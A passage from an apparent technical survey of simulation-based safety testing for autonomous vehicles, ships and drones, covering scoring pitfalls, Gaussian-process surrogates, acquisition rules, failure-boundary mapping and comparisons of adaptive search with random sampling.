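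A car that reacts instantly needs v²/16 metres to stop. The part of the parameter space where d is less than this has an area of about 201, compared with 361 for the whole failure region. So in more than half of the failure region, the car would crash even if it reacted instantly, and a search for the lowest score goes directly to that part. These crashes may still matter if the system under test chose the speed, because choosing to drive at 30 m/s when the car can see only 20 m ahead is itself a fault.

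In other cases, another road user causes the crash. *AuthSim* (2025) describes how methods controlling the surrounding traffic often find crashes by making another vehicle ram a car that is driving normally. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) used an approximate test of whether the car could have avoided each collision. With the built-in driver of CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, only 24–40% of the collisions found by three search methods were avoidable. The share for the paper's own method rose to 80–84% in two other configurations, one of which used a different driver.

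One remedy is to filter the results. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) assigns fault by geometry. A car is at fault if it drives into something ahead of it, but not if it was standing still, or if another car hit it from behind and it was not changing lanes. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), which inserts hazards into a car's path, marks a collision as unavoidable if steady braking at up to 8 m/s² would not have prevented it. When the models had only half a second to look ahead, it marked 22% of the samples in one dataset and 28% in another as unavoidable. Excluding these samples changed the main result by at most 0.2 percentage points, so unavoidable crashes do not always distort a comparison.

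Filtering out useless crashes afterwards still wastes the runs that produced them. In *Dynasto*, Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) built the filter into the score. They trained a simulated vehicle to cause crashes and gave it a large reward only if it had kept a safe distance when it cut in or braked. The safe distance depends on both cars' speeds, their braking and a reaction time of 0.2 s. It is 32.5 m if the car behind drives at 25 m/s and the one in front at 20 m/s. On both driving controllers they tested, this vehicle found more valid failures than one rewarded for every crash.

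What counts as valid still depends on the assumptions. If both cars drive at 25 m/s, the formula requires only 10 m between them, which the car behind covers in 0.4 s. Many people would blame a driver who cut in that close, but a crash that followed would count against the system under test.

### Mixed units and sudden jumps

The combined score for the boat also depends on the units. If the tester measures distance in kilometres, its margin becomes 0.004, which is now lower than the speed margin of 0.5. The score then reflects the distance margin instead of the speed margin, although the boat has done the same thing. Changing units never turns a pass into a fail, but it can change the direction of the search.

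Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini measured this effect on a model of a car's automatic transmission. One requirement limited both the car's speed and its engine's revolutions per minute. They multiplied the speed and its limit by different factors and ran a standard search tool 30 times for each. In one version of the test, the tool found a violation in 15 runs at the original scale, in all 30 when they divided the speed by 100, and in none when they multiplied it by 10. Dividing by 100 probably made the speed margin the lower one, which directed the search toward breaking the speed limit, the easier violation to find. Multiplying by 10 made the search fail even though it brought the two quantities closer in size, so putting quantities on a similar scale is not a reliable fix.

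Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini instead kept the two conditions separate. Their method tries to violate one condition at a time, favouring whichever has recently shown more progress relative to its own earlier values. It found violations in 27 to 29 of 30 runs at every scale. Testers can also keep the scores separate throughout and search for trade-offs between them.

Pedersen and colleagues rescale every score and clip it to the range from −1 to 1. This makes rules easier to compare, but all runs that pass by a wide margin score exactly 1, which again leaves the search with no slope to follow.

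Scores can also jump when a small change in a test case makes a different rule apply. *Staying on Spec* (2026), which monitors ships' compliance with the collision regulations, treats an encounter as head-on if the other ship approaches from within 10 degrees of straight ahead. If the other ship is 9 degrees to port, the monitored ship must turn to starboard. At 11 degrees, the monitored ship has the right of way and must hold its course, so making that turn early is a violation. A surrogate model that expects nearby test cases to have similar scores will predict badly near the jump. Testing each type of encounter separately avoids this problem.

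Lin, Li and Althoff (2022), in *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates*, wanted a score that changes smoothly and falls as a violation becomes more likely. Suppose two cars are equally far from the edge of their lane, but one is steering towards it. A score based only on distance would be the same for both. Lin and colleagues instead simulated many paths the car could take next and counted how often it would still satisfy a condition, such as staying in its lane. This required much more computing, so they trained a statistical model to estimate the result. They developed the score mainly to help cars plan their movements, and tested it on recorded traffic.

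### Measures that miss the harm

A smooth, correctly scaled score can still measure the wrong thing. Minimum distance, for example, is the same whether a car passes 1 m from a pedestrian at 2 m/s or at 20 m/s, although a collision at the higher speed would be far more likely to kill. Some measures therefore include severity. The Pedestrian Risk Index, which Westhofen and colleagues describe, multiplies the extra time the car would need to stop before the crossing by the square of the predicted impact speed, and sums the result over the encounter. For the same extra time, an impact at 20 m/s counts a hundred times as much as one at 2 m/s.

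A safety score can also reward a system for doing nothing. A ship that never leaves port would score perfectly on distance from other traffic, so *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic* (Torben et al., 2022) also requires the ship under test to complete its mission.

Closeness to a crash can be too narrow a target even when the aim is to find crashes. In *From Conflicts to Collisions*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that searches guided by it keep refining scenarios that are already close to a collision and overlook other hazards. Their method first searches for conflicts, an earlier stage of danger, and then alters those scenarios to produce collisions. On Apollo, the driving system that ComOpT also tested, it found up to 12 types of collision in a single run, twice as many as the best earlier methods, and needed fewer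 simulations.

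## Choosing the next test from a model of earlier results

Once every run has a test score, the tester can fit a surrogate model to the scores and use it to choose the next test case. The best-known surrogate is the Gaussian process, whose older name is kriging. For each untried case, it gives a predicted score and a standard deviation, which measures how far off the prediction is likely to be. An acquisition rule uses these two numbers to pick the next case. Statisticians call this cycle of fitting and testing Bayesian optimisation when the aim is to find the lowest or highest value of something slow to compute.

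### How a Gaussian process predicts a score

A Gaussian process starts from the assumption that similar test cases have similar scores. A formula called the kernel makes this precise. It takes two test cases and gives the covariance of their scores, which is high if the two scores should be high or low together. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel. For two test cases a and b that differ in one parameter, it is

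k(a, b) = s² × exp(−(a − b)² / (2ℓ²))

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores before any run, and ℓ is the length scale, which sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance. Dividing the kernel by s² gives a correlation, which is 1 for identical cases, 0.61 for cases one length scale apart, 0.14 at two length scales and 0.01 at three. With several parameters, each has its own length scale, and the formula divides each squared distance by the square of its length scale, then adds the results.

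In the braking example, suppose the obstacle is 50 m away and only the speed varies. The tester's two runs so far scored +15 at 20 m/s and −13 at 28 m/s. Let the length scale be 8 m/s, s be 20 m, and the expected score before any run be zero. The two runs are one length scale apart, so their correlation is 0.61.

To predict the score at 24 m/s, the Gaussian process takes a weighted sum of the two known scores. The new speed is half a length scale from each run, so its correlation with each is 0.88. The weights would be 0.88 if the runs were independent, but the runs have a correlation of 0.61 with each other, so each weight shrinks to 0.88/(1 + 0.61) = 0.55. The predicted score is 0.55 × 15 − 0.55 × 13 = +1.1 m. The two runs also reduce the variance from 400 to about 12, so the standard deviation falls from 20 m to 3.5 m.

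For any number of runs, the predicted mean and variance at a new case x are

μ(x) = kᵀK⁻¹y

σ²(x) = s² − kᵀK⁻¹k

where y is the list of known scores, K is a matrix with the kernel value for every pair of runs, and k is the list of kernel values between x and each run. The product K⁻¹k gives the weights. If the simulator has random noise, the tester adds the noise variance to the diagonal of K, and the prediction no longer has to pass exactly through each known score.

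| New speed | Weight of the run at 20 m/s | Weight of the run at 28 m/s | Predicted score | Standard deviation | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m/s | 0.83 | −0.37 | +17.2 | 14.8 | +35 |
| 24 m/s | 0.55 | 0.55 | +1.1 | 3.5 | +2 |
| 30 m/s | −0.21 | 1.09 | −17.3 | 3.7 | −21.25 |

All three true scores are within 1.2 standard deviations of their predictions. The prediction at 12 m/s is the least certain because no run is near that speed, and it has started to move back towards zero. The score fell between the runs at 20 and 28 m/s, and the negative weights continue that trend, so the score should be higher below 20 m/s and lower above 28 m/s.

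Once the tester has fixed the kernel, the standard deviation depends only on where the runs are and not on their scores, because the variance formula does not contain y. Suppose a software fault weakened the brakes at speeds between 23 and 25 m/s. The prediction at 24 m/s would still be +1.1 with a standard deviation of 3.5, because neither run falls in that band. A small standard deviation therefore means that there are runs nearby, and it is reassuring only if the score changes as smoothly as the kernel assumes.

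### Fitting the length scale

Testers rarely know the length scale beforehand, so software estimates it, along with s and the noise, from the runs. The usual method is to choose the values that make the observed scores most probable. For n runs, the logarithm of that probability is

log p = −½ yᵀK⁻¹y − ½ log|K| − (n/2) log 2π

The first term is low when the scores would be unlikely under the chosen values. The second penalises values that make the model so flexible that it could fit almost any scores.

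A third braking run at 12 m/s scores +35. With s still at 20 m, the three scores are 1.8 times as probable under a length scale of 8 m/s as under 2 m/s, and 2.2 times as probable as under 16 m/s, which is weak evidence for 8 m/s. The first two scores alone are 1.7 times as probable under 2 m/s as under 8 m/s. With a length scale of 2 m/s, the predicted score at 24 m/s would have had a standard deviation of 19.6 m instead of 3.5 m, so the next test chosen could have been very different. This is one reason to begin with a fixed design of several runs per parameter before using the model to choose tests.

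### Where Gaussian processes break down

A Gaussian process predicts badly near sudden jumps in the score, such as those between types of ship encounter. Fitting it to data that include such a jump may also produce a short length scale everywhere, which makes the model needlessly uncertain where the score is smooth.

Flat scores are another problem, because they give a surrogate no slope to learn. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) tested a requirement about which gear a car is in. Gears are whole numbers, so the score stays at fixed levels, such as 0.5, however close the car is to an unwanted gear change.

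One way to handle jumps in the score is to fit many small models instead of one large one. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes Part-X, which repeatedly divides the parameter space into smaller regions and fits a separate Gaussian process in each, so the score needs to be continuous only locally.

Adding parameters weakens the predictions because it moves the runs further apart. If every length scale is half its parameter's range, two random test cases at a typical distance from each other have a correlation of 0.51 with two parameters, 0.14 with six, and 0.0025 with 18, the number that Bolbot and colleagues used to describe ship encounters. With 18 parameters, a run gives almost no information about any other. Using a separate length scale for each parameter helps if only a few parameters matter, since a very long length scale removes a parameter's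 effect on the kernel, but there must be enough runs to identify which parameters matter.

Fitting a Gaussian process to many runs is slow because the time needed to invert K grows with the cube of the number of runs. Ten times as many runs take a thousand times as long. For 10,000 runs, K has 100 million entries. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several surrogates trained on logs of 5,099 to 12,000 runs, but gave the Gaussian process only 2,000 or 3,000 of them.

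Neural networks scale better to large datasets. Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, trained a small network on 2,716 simulated drone flights. It takes the size, position and rotation of two obstacles and predicts how close the drone will come to them. A single network gives no standard deviation, so testers who need one often train several networks and measure how much their predictions differ. Random forests, which average many decision trees, can provide an uncertainty in a similar way and can fit sudden jumps in the output well.

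Xu and colleagues built a surrogate that predicts the course of a run as well as its result. It is a world model, a neural network that learns how a situation changes from one moment to the next. Given a new test case, it generates several imagined runs step by step and estimates how likely each is to end in failure. It learns from a log of every step the system under test took during its own training, whereas most surrogates use only the starting conditions and the result.

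### Four acquisition rules

Suppose no test has failed yet, the lowest score so far is 5, and there are two candidates for the next test. The surrogate predicts a score of 4 for case A, with a standard deviation of 1, so A will probably score slightly lower than any earlier test. It predicts a score of 12 for case B, with a standard deviation of 10, so B will probably pass comfortably but might score very low. Testing A is exploitation and testing B is exploration. The four best-known rules do not all select the same case.

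**Probability of improvement**, which Harold Kushner proposed in 1964, chooses the case most likely to score below the lowest score so far. If f is that lowest score and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, the probability is Φ((f − μ)/σ). This is Φ(1) = 0.84 for A and Φ(−0.7) = 0.24 for B, so the rule chooses A. It does not account for how large the improvement would be.

**Expected improvement**, which Jonas Mockus developed in the 1970s, does. It is the average amount by which a case would undercut the lowest score, counting zero whenever it does not. With z = (f − μ)/σ and φ for the height of the normal curve, the formula is

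EI = (f − μ) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z)

For A this gives 1 × 0.841 + 1 × 0.242 = 1.08. For B it gives −7 × 0.242 + 10 × 0.312 = 1.43, so the rule chooses B. B usually doesn't beat 5, but it occasionally scores so far below 5 that its result is still higher than A's 1.08.

**The lower confidence bound** is the predicted score minus a chosen number of standard deviations, μ − κσ, and the tester runs the case with the lowest bound. With κ = 2, the bound is 2 for A and −8 for B, so the tester runs B. A would have the lower bound only if κ were below 0.89. The tester can thus set the amount of exploration directly by changing κ. *SimulCost* (2026), a benchmark for physics simulations, uses 2.576 standard deviations.

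**Thompson sampling**, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for medical trials, makes the choice partly random. The computer draws one complete curve of scores at random from the Gaussian process and runs the case where that curve is lowest. If A and B are far enough apart for their scores to be independent, B's score is lower than A's in 21% of draws, so the rule usually chooses A but sometimes tries B.

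| Rule | Case A | Case B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of improvement | 0.84 | 0.24 | A |
| Expected improvement | 1.08 | 1.43 | B |
| Lower confidence bound, κ = 2 | 2 | −8 | B |
| Thompson sampling | chosen in 79% of draws | chosen in 21% of draws | usually A |

A tester who wants a failure should run B, which has a Φ(−1.2), or about 12%, chance of scoring below zero, compared with about 1 in 30,000 for A. Probability of improvement favors A because it counts any improvement on the current record, however small. The usual correction is to require a minimum margin of improvement. In this example, any margin above 1.9 switches the choice to B, and a margin of 5 makes the probability of improvement equal to the probability of failure.

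All four rules keep searching for lower scores after finding a failure, so they tend to collect ever worse crashes. Other rules target the predicted failure boundary instead. Some software uses more than one rule. For example, the Bayesian optimiser in *Sequential Design of Genetic Circuits Under Uncertainty With Reinforcement Learning* (2026) switches at random among probability of improvement, expected improvement and a confidence bound.

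Applying any of these rules requires another search of the parameter space, this time on the surrogate. SimulCost evaluates its rule at 10,000 random points, runs a separate local search from several starting points, and simulates only the best candidate.

### Bayesian optimisation of a highway planner

*Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (Awasthi, Imran and colleagues, 2025), a study at the Politecnico di Milano, shows how much the rule and the score matter in practice. The study tested a motion planner that follows or overtakes a slower vehicle on a straight two-lane highway. At each moment, the planner solves an optimisation problem to choose the steering and acceleration. Keeping clear of the other vehicle is a strict condition of that problem, so the car never hit it in these tests.

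The planner failed in two other ways. Sometimes it swerved to overtake and left the road. In other cases the optimisation problem had no solution from the start, so the car had no plan.

The first logical scenario had three parameters: the speed of the car (5 to 25 m/s), the speed of the vehicle ahead (0 to 20 m/s) and the initial distance between them (50 to 100 m). Awasthi and colleagues first ran a full grid of 11 values per parameter, or 1,331 runs, to locate the failures. They then tested whether Bayesian optimisation could find one failure of each type in fewer runs.

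The experiments used two scores. The first was the car's largest sideways displacement, where more than 3.5 m counted as leaving the road. The second was the solver's status, recorded as one number if it found a plan and another if it didn't. Each score was combined with Thompson sampling and with probability of improvement, and each of the four settings was repeated ten times. Every repeat began with 15 runs chosen by Latin hypercube sampling and was limited to 150 runs.

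| Score | Acquisition rule | Repeats that found both failure types |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways displacement | Thompson sampling | 10 of 10 |
| Solver status | Thompson sampling | 10 of 10 |
| Sideways displacement | Probability of improvement | 5 of 10 |
| Solver status | Probability of improvement | 8 of 10 |

With the displacement score, probability of improvement found a place where the car left the road and then kept testing near it. The score made this worse because it rated a solver failure the same as a car staying safely in its lane. When the solver found no plan, the simulator recorded no movement, so the displacement stayed at its starting value of 1.75 m. This steered the search away from the areas around solver failures.

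The solver status had the opposite effect. Every run that found a plan had the same score, so the Gaussian process had no differences among those runs to exploit, and the search moved into untested areas until it found a solver failure by chance. Awasthi and colleagues also tried expected improvement and a confidence bound but did not publish the results.

The second scenario added the car's starting position in its lane, wind gusts of up to 25 m/s and road friction ranging from ice to dry asphalt. The planner had no model of wind or friction, and the car left the road in almost a third of the 19,800 runs on the new grid. Every search now began with 30 runs and used Thompson sampling. With the displacement score alone, the searches quickly found runs in which the car left the road, but they were slow and erratic at finding solver failures, with one repeat taking 472 runs.

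The team then alternated between fitting the surrogate to the displacement and to the solver status, switching each round. This lowered both the average number of runs needed to find a solver failure and the variation between repeats. Alternating is a simple way to use two scores. Pareto methods are more elaborate and keep both scores throughout.

### Would random sampling have done as well?

Awasthi and colleagues conclude that their method was one to two orders of magnitude more efficient than the full grid. In the three-parameter case, the average number of runs needed to find each failure type was below 100 in every setting where they reported one, compared with 1,331 for the grid. But a grid search could also stop once it had found one failure of each type. They did not compare their method with random sampling, although their grid results are enough to estimate how random sampling would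 have performed.

Of the 1,331 grid runs, 52 were solver failures and 56 were cars leaving the road. If a failure type makes up a share p of the grid, random draws find it after 1/p runs on average, which is 25.6 runs for the solver failures and 23.8 for the cars leaving the road. The average number of draws needed to find both is

1/p₁ + 1/p₂ − 1/(p₁ + p₂) = 25.6 + 23.8 − 12.3 ≈ 37

On the six-parameter grid, the solver failed in 720 runs and the car left the road in 6,174. The same formula shows that random sampling would need 27.5 + 3.2 − 2.9, or about 28, runs on average to find both kinds of failure. That is fewer than the 30 runs Bayesian optimisation used before it chose its first test.

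An average below 100 is therefore no evidence of an advantage over random sampling. Some settings were clearly worse than random sampling. In 150 random draws from the three-parameter grid, the chance of missing either failure type is about 0.4%, but probability of improvement with the displacement score missed one in half of its repeats. On the larger grid, the search took 472 runs to find a solver failure. Random draws would have about a 1 in 40 million chance of taking that long, so the displacement score almost certainly led the search away from those failures.

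These figures depend on how common the failures were. If failures had been much rarer, a search guided by a useful score could have avoided most of the runs that random sampling needs. The full grid also mapped the whole failure region, which neither kind of sampling does.

### Studies that include a random baseline

Several studies from 2026 did make the comparison. In drone tests, Shrinah and colleagues tried to place two obstacles so that the drone would pass within 1.5 m of one. Their method generates many random layouts, keeps those with the lowest predicted clearance, swaps some for others that make the set more varied, and then simulates the final set. Of 900 simulations, 375 (42%) produced a close pass, compared with 265 of 2,716 (about 10%) for the random generator that had supplied the training data.

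The fourfold improvement does not count the simulations used for training. With those included, the method produced 640 close passes in 3,616 simulations, compared with about 353 expected at the random generator's rate. That is a 1.8-fold improvement, which would grow if the tester used the network for more missions. The comparison is also imperfect because the random generator worked on a single straight flight, while the 900 guided runs covered three other missions.

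The network was less accurate on those missions. Its typical error in predicting the clearance was 0.5 m on the flight it had trained on, 0.7 m on a mission that crossed the obstacle area once, and 1.4 to 1.5 m on two that crossed it more often. The largest of these errors are about the size of the threshold for a close pass. Shrinah and colleagues also scored their method against past entries in a drone-testing competition. It came first under the 2025 rules, but an entry that generated its tests pseudo-randomly came second, ahead of five other tools.

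Xu and colleagues tested three systems that had learned by trial and error: a car that parks itself, a simulated humanoid that has to stay upright, and a small self-driving car called DonkeyCar. Each method proposed 50 test cases per repeat, and the team counted the failures that were not already in the training log. The table compares random sampling, a Gaussian process that ranked 3,000 candidates, and the best version of the world model. It also shows the number of failures expected in 50 random cases, estimated from how often the finished system failed when the team reran cases from its log.

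| System | Random sampling | Expected from the log | Gaussian process | World model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 14.5 |
| Humanoid | at most 4 | 3.3 | 7.6 | 21.5 |
| DonkeyCar | fewer than 1 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 12.2 |

On parking and the humanoid, random sampling found about as many failures as expected from the log, and the Gaussian process found roughly twice as many. On DonkeyCar, the random sampling result looks far too low for a system that failed on 12.8% of the rerun cases. The Gaussian process found barely more failures there than would be expected from random sampling based on the log.

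The world model found more failures on all three systems. Part of its advantage came from the search method rather than the surrogate. On parking, it found 6.6 failures by ranking candidates and 14.5 by starting from known failures and improving on them step by step. Its predictions were also better. Halving the length of the predicted runs made the model clearly worse at separating failures from passes on every system.

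A search that only exploited this same accuracy could keep returning to cases already in the log. On DonkeyCar, a genetic algorithm guided by the world model produced about 37 failures in 50 tests, but 33 of them exactly repeated logged cases. Only 3.8 were new, whereas only ranking fresh candidates with the world model produced 12.2 new failures.

The broadest comparison comes from ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that look for violations of temporal-logic requirements. Khandait and colleagues report ten attempts per tool and requirement, each usually limited to 1,500 simulations. The models are small control systems without cameras or traffic, but the tests cover many requirements. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested most of the same requirements with a large language model, which read the requirement and all earlier results before proposing the next test, and they limited it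 to 100 simulations. Each cell gives the number of successful attempts out of ten, then the average number of simulations in those attempts.

| Requirement | Random sampling | Bayesian optimisation | Part-X | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car stays below a speed of 120 for 20 s | 0 | 0 | 10; 35 | 10; 1 |
| A car that keeps its engine below 3,000 rpm stays below a speed of 35 for 4 s | 10; 74 | 10; 187 | 10; 134 | 10; 3 |
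| A car that shifts into fourth gear stays in it for 2.5 s | 3; 932 | 6; 1,008 | 3; 863 | 0 |
| Five cars in a row all keep their distance | 7; 338 | 10; 232 | 9; 682 | 10; 9 |
| A levitating magnet settles near its target | 10; 39 | 10; 367 | 10; 15 | 1; 97 |
| A pacemaker gives 8 to 15 pulses in 10 s | 8; 572 | 10; 201 | 10; 24 | not tested |

Of the 21 requirements that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues list, random sampling violated 12 in all ten attempts, so any method that starts with enough random runs will look successful on those. The Bayesian optimiser in the table makes 100 random runs before it uses its Gaussian process. On many of the easier requirements it succeeded within those 100 runs, so its acquisition rule played no part. It also has to divide its 1,500 simulations among all the requirements for a model, which puts it at a disadvantage. Participants could also choose how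 to describe the inputs, which may explain some large differences, such as the one for the magnet.

The evidence for adaptive testing is stronger on the harder requirements. Bayesian optimisation was more reliable than random sampling on the pacemaker and the row of cars. Part-X needed an average of 35 simulations to make the car exceed a speed of 120, which random sampling never did in 15,000 simulations. On the engine-speed requirement, however, random sampling was faster than both Bayesian optimisation and Part-X.

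The competition's results on an engine's fuel controller probably overstate the advantage of Bayesian optimisation over random sampling. Random sampling failed in all ten attempts, while Bayesian optimisation succeeded in all ten after 102 simulations on average, almost as soon as its random phase ended. But three other tools needed fewer than six simulations on average, and Part-X estimated that 59% to 73% of the possible inputs violate the requirement, although the organisers could not validate the violations it reported. If that estimate is even roughly right, random sampling of the same inputs should have succeeded within a few runs. A difference in the set-up is more likely to explain its failure than the difficulty of the search.

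The language model, a small OpenAI model called GPT-5 mini, found a violation of six requirements with its first simulation in every attempt. To make the car exceed 120, it had to choose full throttle and no brakes. Each proposal took much longer than an acquisition rule would, at 82 seconds per round on the automatic-transmission model, so the approach makes most sense when simulations are slow. It also did worse than random sampling on the magnet, where the input names gave it little useful information.

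Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested how much those names mattered, using an even smaller model. When they numbered the inputs instead of naming them and gave the model only the scores of earlier runs, it needed 25 simulations on average to break the speed limit and failed in one attempt out of ten. When they added the names and the requirement itself, it succeeded every time and needed an average of 1.4 simulations. Most of the saving on this requirement therefore came from information the model already had about what a throttle and a brake do, which a Gaussian process has to learn from the runs.

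## Mapping the boundary between passing and failing

The failure boundary helps the braking car's maker decide how fast the car may drive when the camera sees only 50 m ahead. At that distance, crashes begin at about 24.6 m/s, so the maker could set the limit of the operational design domain somewhat below that speed. Knowing the worst case, 30 m/s with the obstacle at 20 m, does not help with this decision. Testers can also use the boundary to choose cases for costly track trials. A case deep inside the failure region will almost certainly fail on the track too. Two nearly identical cases on opposite sides of the boundary are a better use of track time because they show whether the simulator puts the boundary in the right place.

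Statisticians call this task level-set estimation, which means finding where a function lies above or below a threshold. For a test score, the threshold is zero. With one parameter and one crossing, the tester can keep halving the interval. Given a pass at 20 m/s and a crash at 28 m/s, the tester tries 24 m/s (a pass), then 26 m/s (a crash), and after five runs knows the crossing to within 0.25 m/s. With two parameters the boundary is a curve, and with three it is a surface, so two runs can't bracket all of it. It may also be in several separate pieces. Testers therefore fit a surrogate model and use an acquisition rule that chooses runs to locate the boundary instead of the lowest score.

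### Three rules that seek the boundary

All three rules use the predicted score μ and standard deviation σ from a Gaussian process.

The straddle rule comes from Bryan, Schneider and colleagues, in *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries*, who needed it to find which values of seven cosmological parameters fit measurements of the early universe. It picks the case with the highest value of

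straddle(x) = 1.96σ(x) − |μ(x)|

The value is positive when the 95% interval around the prediction contains zero, which means the prediction is still too uncertain to classify the case as a pass or a fail.

Echard, Gayton and Lemaire (2011), in *AK-MCS*, a method for estimating how often structures fail, used a ratio instead, and picked the case where it is lowest:

U(x) = |μ(x)| / σ(x)

If the model's assumptions hold, the probability that it misclassifies a case is Φ(−U), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

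The targeted error criterion of Picheny, Ginsbourger and colleagues, in *Adaptive Designs of Experiments for Accurate Approximation of a Target Region*, published in 2010, judges a candidate by how much it would improve the whole map. It picks the new case that minimises

∫ σ²new(x) W(x) dx

where σ²new is the variance that would remain at x after the new run. The tester can calculate this before running anything, because the variance does not depend on the scores. The weight W is large where the score is likely to be near zero:

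W(x) = exp(−μ² / (2(σ² + ε²))) / √(2π(σ² + ε²))

The constant ε sets the width of the band around the boundary. Picheny and colleagues set it to about 5% of the range of scores and found that the exact value mattered little.

### One choice on the braking car

The values below come from applying the three rules to the Gaussian process fitted earlier to the runs at 20 and 28 m/s with the obstacle at 50 m. The next test must be at 12, 24 or 30 m/s, and ε = 3 m. The last column shows how much of the weighted error between 10 and 30 m/s would remain after each candidate run.

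| Speed | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Straddle | U | Targeted error remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m/s | +17.2 | 14.8 | +12 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 24 m/s | +1.1 | 3.5 | +6 | 0.3 | 51% |
| 30 m/s | −17.3 | 3.7 | −10 | 4.7 | 73% |

No rule picks 30 m/s, where the model already predicts a crash with near certainty. U picks 24 m/s, where the model's predicted outcome has a 38% chance of being wrong, compared with 12% at 12 m/s. The other two rules pick 12 m/s because no run has tested low speeds and a second failure region could lie there. That run scores +35. The straddle value is then about +4 at 24 m/s and about −9 at 30 m/s, so the straddle rule next refines the known crossing.

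U would take longer to select cases elsewhere. If the tester could choose any speed, some speed would always have a predicted score of exactly zero, and U would select it however small the standard deviation there had become. Bryan and colleagues saw this with an entropy rule, which ranks cases in the same order as U. It found one point on the boundary and kept sampling there. The table shows how many runs each rule needed to classify 99% of points correctly on two functions with two parameters, and 95% on one with four.

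| Rule | Two parameters, smooth | Two parameters, with jumps | Four parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 617 | 7,727 | 6,254 |
| Highest entropy | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | 6,121 |
| Highest standard deviation | 207 | 4,306 | 2,320 |
| Straddle | 106 | 963 | 1,265 |

In practice, U is used to choose from a finite list of candidates. *Principle of AK methods*, the documentation of one software implementation, describes picking the candidate with the lowest U from a random sample. Once the sampled cases near the known boundary have been settled, the candidate with the lowest U lies away from that boundary.

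The multiplier in the straddle rule sets the balance between refining the boundary and exploring elsewhere. For the braking car the multiplier was 1.96, and any value below 1.43 would have put the next run at 24 m/s. Inatsu, Takeno and colleagues (2024), in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms*, draw the multiplier at random in every round, so the balance changes from round to round.

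The targeted criterion also divides its runs between separate failure regions and gaps in coverage. Picheny and colleagues tried it on a function with two failure regions, starting from five fixed points. Of the next eleven runs, four went to one region, three went to the other and four filled gaps. On a function with six parameters, the typical spread of errors near the boundary was 2.5 times smaller than with 90 evenly spread runs, but errors far from the boundary were larger. That test favored the method because the team gave the model the true length scale.

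### Verifying a controller

*Active Sampling for Closed-loop Statistical Verification of Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (Quindlen, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) applied the entropy rule to control systems. Its hardest case was a small aircraft's autopilot, which had to turn the aircraft to a new heading without gaining or losing more than 35 feet of altitude. The parameters were the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and heading, and one of its moments of inertia.

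The team repeated each experiment 100 times from different random starting runs and compared the entropy rule with testing wherever the standard deviation was highest.

| System | Parameters | Possible cases | Runs | Share of misclassified cases, relative to the comparison rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive controller | 2 | 40,401 | 350 | 24% lower |
| Same controller, stricter requirements | 3 | 214,221 | 1,050 | 35% lower |
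| Aircraft autopilot | 4 | 937,692 | 500 | 37% lower |

On the autopilot, 500 runs were enough to predict the outcome of more than 97% of the possible cases, on average.

The entropy rule failed in the earlier study but succeeded here, probably because Quindlen and colleagues chose cases differently. They drew batches of five or ten at random, favouring high entropy and penalising cases that resembled others in the batch, rather than always taking the case with the highest entropy. This spread the runs along the boundary. They also found that when they left the length scales at their initial values instead of refitting them, more runs could make the predictions worse.

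### From simulated boundaries to sea trials

Underwater vehicles on long missions can behave in several distinct ways, which a single score may hide. Mullins (2018), in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, sorted runs into performance modes, such as completing the mission safely, completing it but breaking a safety rule, or failing at both. The search targeted scenarios where a small change switches the mode. It scored each candidate scenario by multiplying the variation in results among the nearest earlier runs by their distance from the candidate. Varied results suggest a boundary nearby, and a large distance suggests that the area has been sampled little, so the product balances the same two aims as the straddle rule.

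Mullins compared the method with a Sobol sequence on a simulated mission with 18 parameters, including tides, obstacles and time windows, and collected about 850,000 valid runs with each. The method does not need a Gaussian process, which would have needed a matrix with over 700 billion entries for that many runs.

The adaptive search found more of the rare outcomes, and its runs lay on average about 10% closer to a boundary. This gain is larger than it sounds, because if all 18 parameters mattered equally, reducing the spacing of evenly spread runs by 10% would take nearly seven times as many runs.

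Pairs of neighbouring runs on opposite sides of a boundary helped explain the vehicle's decisions. In one pair, a slightly shorter time window for sending data made the vehicle stop trying to pass a barrier sooner. This saved enough fuel to finish the mission, but the vehicle later had to cross a forbidden area to get home.

For trials at a US Navy range in November 2017, Mullins and colleagues chose five such pairs from about 120,000 simulated scenarios. Before the trials, they simulated 2,000 small variations of each chosen scenario. Most of the scenarios were much closer to a boundary than they had appeared in the original runs, and some lay next to boundaries that the search had missed.

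At sea, the currents bore almost no relation to the simulator's tidal data, and the vehicle's speed also differed. Two pairs of scenarios still behaved as predicted. In another pair, the vehicle abandoned a waypoint in the expected scenario but then took a different route. In the remaining two pairs, both scenarios fell on the same side of the boundary until the team changed the time windows or the starting battery charge. The two scenarios in a trial pair therefore need to be close enough to locate the boundary, but not so close that an error in the simulator puts both on the same side.

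### Setting the limits of operation

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Performance Boundary Identification of Highly Automated Vehicles*, used the boundary to propose an operational design domain. In their test scenario, an automated car drove between two human-driven cars, and the leading car braked suddenly. The parameters were how hard the leading car braked, its gap to the automated car, and the speed of all three cars. Each parameter had 40 values, which gave 64,000 scenarios.

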